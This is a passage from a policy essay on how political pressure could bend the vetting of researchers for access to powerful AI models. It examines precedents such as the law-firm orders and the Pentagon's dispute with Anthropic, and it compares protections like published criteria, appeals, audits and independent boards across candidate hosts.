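Intervention can also help someone. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data center company suspected of smuggling chips to China, until lawyers for its supplier Nvidia contacted them. The department then handed the case to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report summarised by Lau and colleagues. A Commerce spokesman said officials had followed the proper procedure, and the order of events doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer. A drug company could similarly contact a vetting host when one of its scientists was about to fail vetting.

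In all these cases, the government was dealing with companies over cybersecurity or chips. In biology, Anthropic has not said whether officials can reject a name under its partnership with the government on Mythos access.

### Punishing an institution through its people

The closest precedent for punishing an institution through its researchers' access is President Trump's orders against law firms. In March and April 2025 he issued orders against several firms that had represented his opponents or employed people he objected to. Among other penalties, the orders directed agencies to suspend security clearances held by the firms' staff, including people who had nothing to do with the disputed work. Four firms sued, and four federal judges ruled for them, each within about three months. The government appealed. Other firms made deals with Trump, promising free legal work for causes he supported.

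A vetting host would give a president a similar list for universities. If he were angry with Duarte's university about its admissions policy, he could have the host "review" every approval there, which would stop her influenza project and all the others. The government has already used research money this way, freezing more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard in 2025 after the university rejected its demands on hiring, admissions and other matters. A judge ruled that September that the freeze violated the First Amendment, and the government appealed that decision too.

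AI companies are also exposed to political pressure. In February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic because it would not loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Trump told federal agencies to stop working with what he called a "radical left, woke company", according to a TIME article that Vesti.bg published in Bulgarian. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that keeps a company's products out of government contracts.

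The courts have not settled whether this was lawful. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government was probably retaliating against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington let the government keep the risk label until the litigation ends, according to NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies*. By the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the label and use Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). Trump told CNBC that the company was "shaping up".

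There is little evidence that the export controls in June were part of the same quarrel. The government reportedly had other reasons, including Amazon's warning about Fable's safeguards and a South Korean customer that officials believed had ties to China. It lifted the controls within three weeks, and in the same month it asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to limit a release.

The February order is the more worrying precedent for vetting. A host that answered to the president could approve Duarte for OpenAI's models and leave her application for Anthropic's unread, even though she had done nothing wrong. Anthropic would lose a customer as a result.

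### The case for political control

There is still a case for giving politicians a say. Refusing someone a dangerous capability is a security decision, and in a democracy voters can remove the people who make such decisions badly, but they can't remove OpenAI's board. In the TIME article, Conor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compares this to pollution, saying that nobody lets companies decide how much poison may go into his child's drinking water.

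The companies have biases too. Anthropic and OpenAI often gave early access to major business customers, which is understandable but has little to do with who could do the most good with a model. They also make mistakes. Lowenkron and Anderson reported that a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. A non-profit host might avoid the commercial pressure but still favour the kind of scientist its donors know.

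A politician can properly decide even a single person's case. Under Britain's pathogen law, the home secretary signs the order that keeps Pryce out of a laboratory. But the Act makes the home secretary responsible for that decision, and Pryce can appeal to a commission.

Elected officials should decide publicly which functions need an approval and what disqualifies someone, and leave individual cases to the host. Voters can judge a president who announces that nobody may design toxins with AI without a clearance, but they will never hear about a private phone call concerning an applicant such as Duarte. A president who has secret information about an applicant can send it to the host through the FBI, and the host can weigh it under the same rules it applies to information from anyone else.

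### Testing the protections

Published criteria are the easiest protection to adopt. They would stop officials from quietly adding a ground for refusal, and they would let Duarte show that somebody had misapplied one. But they have to be specific. The law firm orders cited the "national interest" to justify the clearance reviews, and if a host published only that phrase as its criterion, applicants could not tell what would disqualify them. Congress could put the grounds for refusal in the statute, as it did for select agents, so that a president would need a new law to change them.

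Career staff would give the decisions some distance from the White House because they have less to gain from pleasing a president than appointees who want better jobs. That protection has weakened, though. In January 2025 Trump revived a plan to remove job protections from career officials whose work influences policy. A reviewer who applies fixed rules to individual applications can make a good case that she doesn't influence policy, but the colleague who drafts the rules may not be able to. The board that hears federal employees' appeals also lacked a quorum for several months in 2025, so a reviewer dismissed for refusing an improper instruction might have waited a long time for a ruling.

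Requiring written reasons helps most against interference in individual cases. An official who has to sign an explanation for rejecting an applicant will find it harder to give a call from the White House as the reason, though he could invent a better one. Courts sometimes catch invented reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. The challengers relied on internal records, so a vetting law should require the host to log every contact from a politician, a company or a donor about a particular applicant. The Justice Department has long limited White House contacts about its individual cases, but only by internal policy, which each administration can rewrite.

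An appeal does little good if the official who gave the instruction makes the final decision. The law firm cases are encouraging because judges with life tenure ruled quickly against a president on a matter he described as national security. But law firms are unusually well equipped to sue, while Duarte would need a lawyer and probably the support of her university, which might fear losing its grants. An independent tribunal with simple forms and a short deadline would suit her better, with a further appeal to a federal court in case the president replaced the tribunal's members.

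An audit of refusal rates could detect a campaign against an institution. If the host refuses 2% of all applicants, a university with 200 applicants should get about four refusals, and it would get ten or more by chance less than 1% of the time. Ten refusals would give an auditor good reason to examine the files, but they would not prove a campaign, because among 200 universities of that size, one or two would probably reach ten by chance. An audit could not show that somebody had singled out a single researcher such as Duarte, because even a laboratory of ten people has about an 18% chance of at least one refusal.

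The auditor also needs protection. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who investigate federal agencies from within, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. The Government Accountability Office would be a safer choice because it works for Congress.

The last protection is a board of several members, who would traditionally serve fixed terms and be removable only for good cause. But in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court let the president remove Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allows a president to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A board that issued binding approvals would exercise much the same kind of power, so Congress could not count on a similar clause to protect its members. The Court has suggested that the Federal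 Reserve is a special case, but it would be hard to argue that a vetting board resembles a central bank.

Slaughter concerned agency leaders and did not abolish civil service protections for ordinary staff. Congress could still require Senate confirmation and published votes. A president who wanted a particular researcher refused would then have to persuade or replace a majority of the board, which takes longer and attracts more attention than replacing one director. But the board would only delay a president who was willing to dismiss every member, as Health Secretary Kennedy did with the vaccine committee.

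### How exposed are the candidates?

| Candidate | Who can replace its leaders | What fixes its criteria | Pressure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSAP | The president and the heads of two departments | A statute lists the grounds for refusing a person | On the CDC's leadership in 2020 and 2025; none publicly known on individual approvals |
| CAISSI | The Commerce Secretary and, in practice, the White House | Nothing, since it has no law of its own | Director removed, reports halted, staff reporting informally to the White House |
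| ASPR | The president and the health secretary | A statute sets its mission but no criteria for vetting | Proposed merger and cancelled vaccine projects |
| UK AISI | British ministers and senior civil servants | Nothing, since it has no law of its own | Reported American attempt to delay its access to models |

The select agent programme is the least exposed to political pressure, at least in its security check. A president could fire the CDC's director, but that wouldn't change an applicant's criminal record, and two departments and the FBI would all have to cooperate to falsify the check. The programme would lose much of this advantage if it began judging research plans, because officials can be pressured far more easily over whether a researcher needs a model than over whether she has been convicted of a crime.

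ASPR would be more vulnerable on that question. In August 2025 HHS began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, that ASPR's research office had been funding. Kennedy, the health secretary, defended the decision by saying that the vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections, but many scientists disputed his account of the evidence. If Duarte's candidate used mRNA, an ASPR reviewer might wonder whether approving her would hurt his career.

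CAISSI has no statute to rely on and no permanent director who could object to political pressure. Such pressure would do less damage if the center wrote standards for others to apply, but a standard can also include a political criterion, and outsiders would notice it only if the center published the standard.

UK AISI also depends on its ministers. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advised the prime minister on AI while in that role, which gave the institute influence but brought it closer to politics. It has not had a year of departures and silence like CAISI's. A British vetting host would also be exposed to pressure that Washington put on American providers.

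Democrats will be able to examine some of this when they take control of Congress in January 2027. Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry, according to Lau and colleagues. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its "ad hoc and unpredictable" limits on model access, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They were in the minority and could not compel an answer, but a committee majority can subpoena the testing framework and the list of trusted partners. The White House could resist in court for months. Congress can also attach conditions to the testing center's budget if the president signs the bill.

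Members of Congress could also put political pressure on the host, although Congress can't fire a vetting official or reverse a refusal by itself. A committee chair who controlled the host's budget could call to ask why it had approved a scientist he disliked, or why an employer in his district was still waiting for approval. The host should log such calls from members of Congress as well as any from the president.
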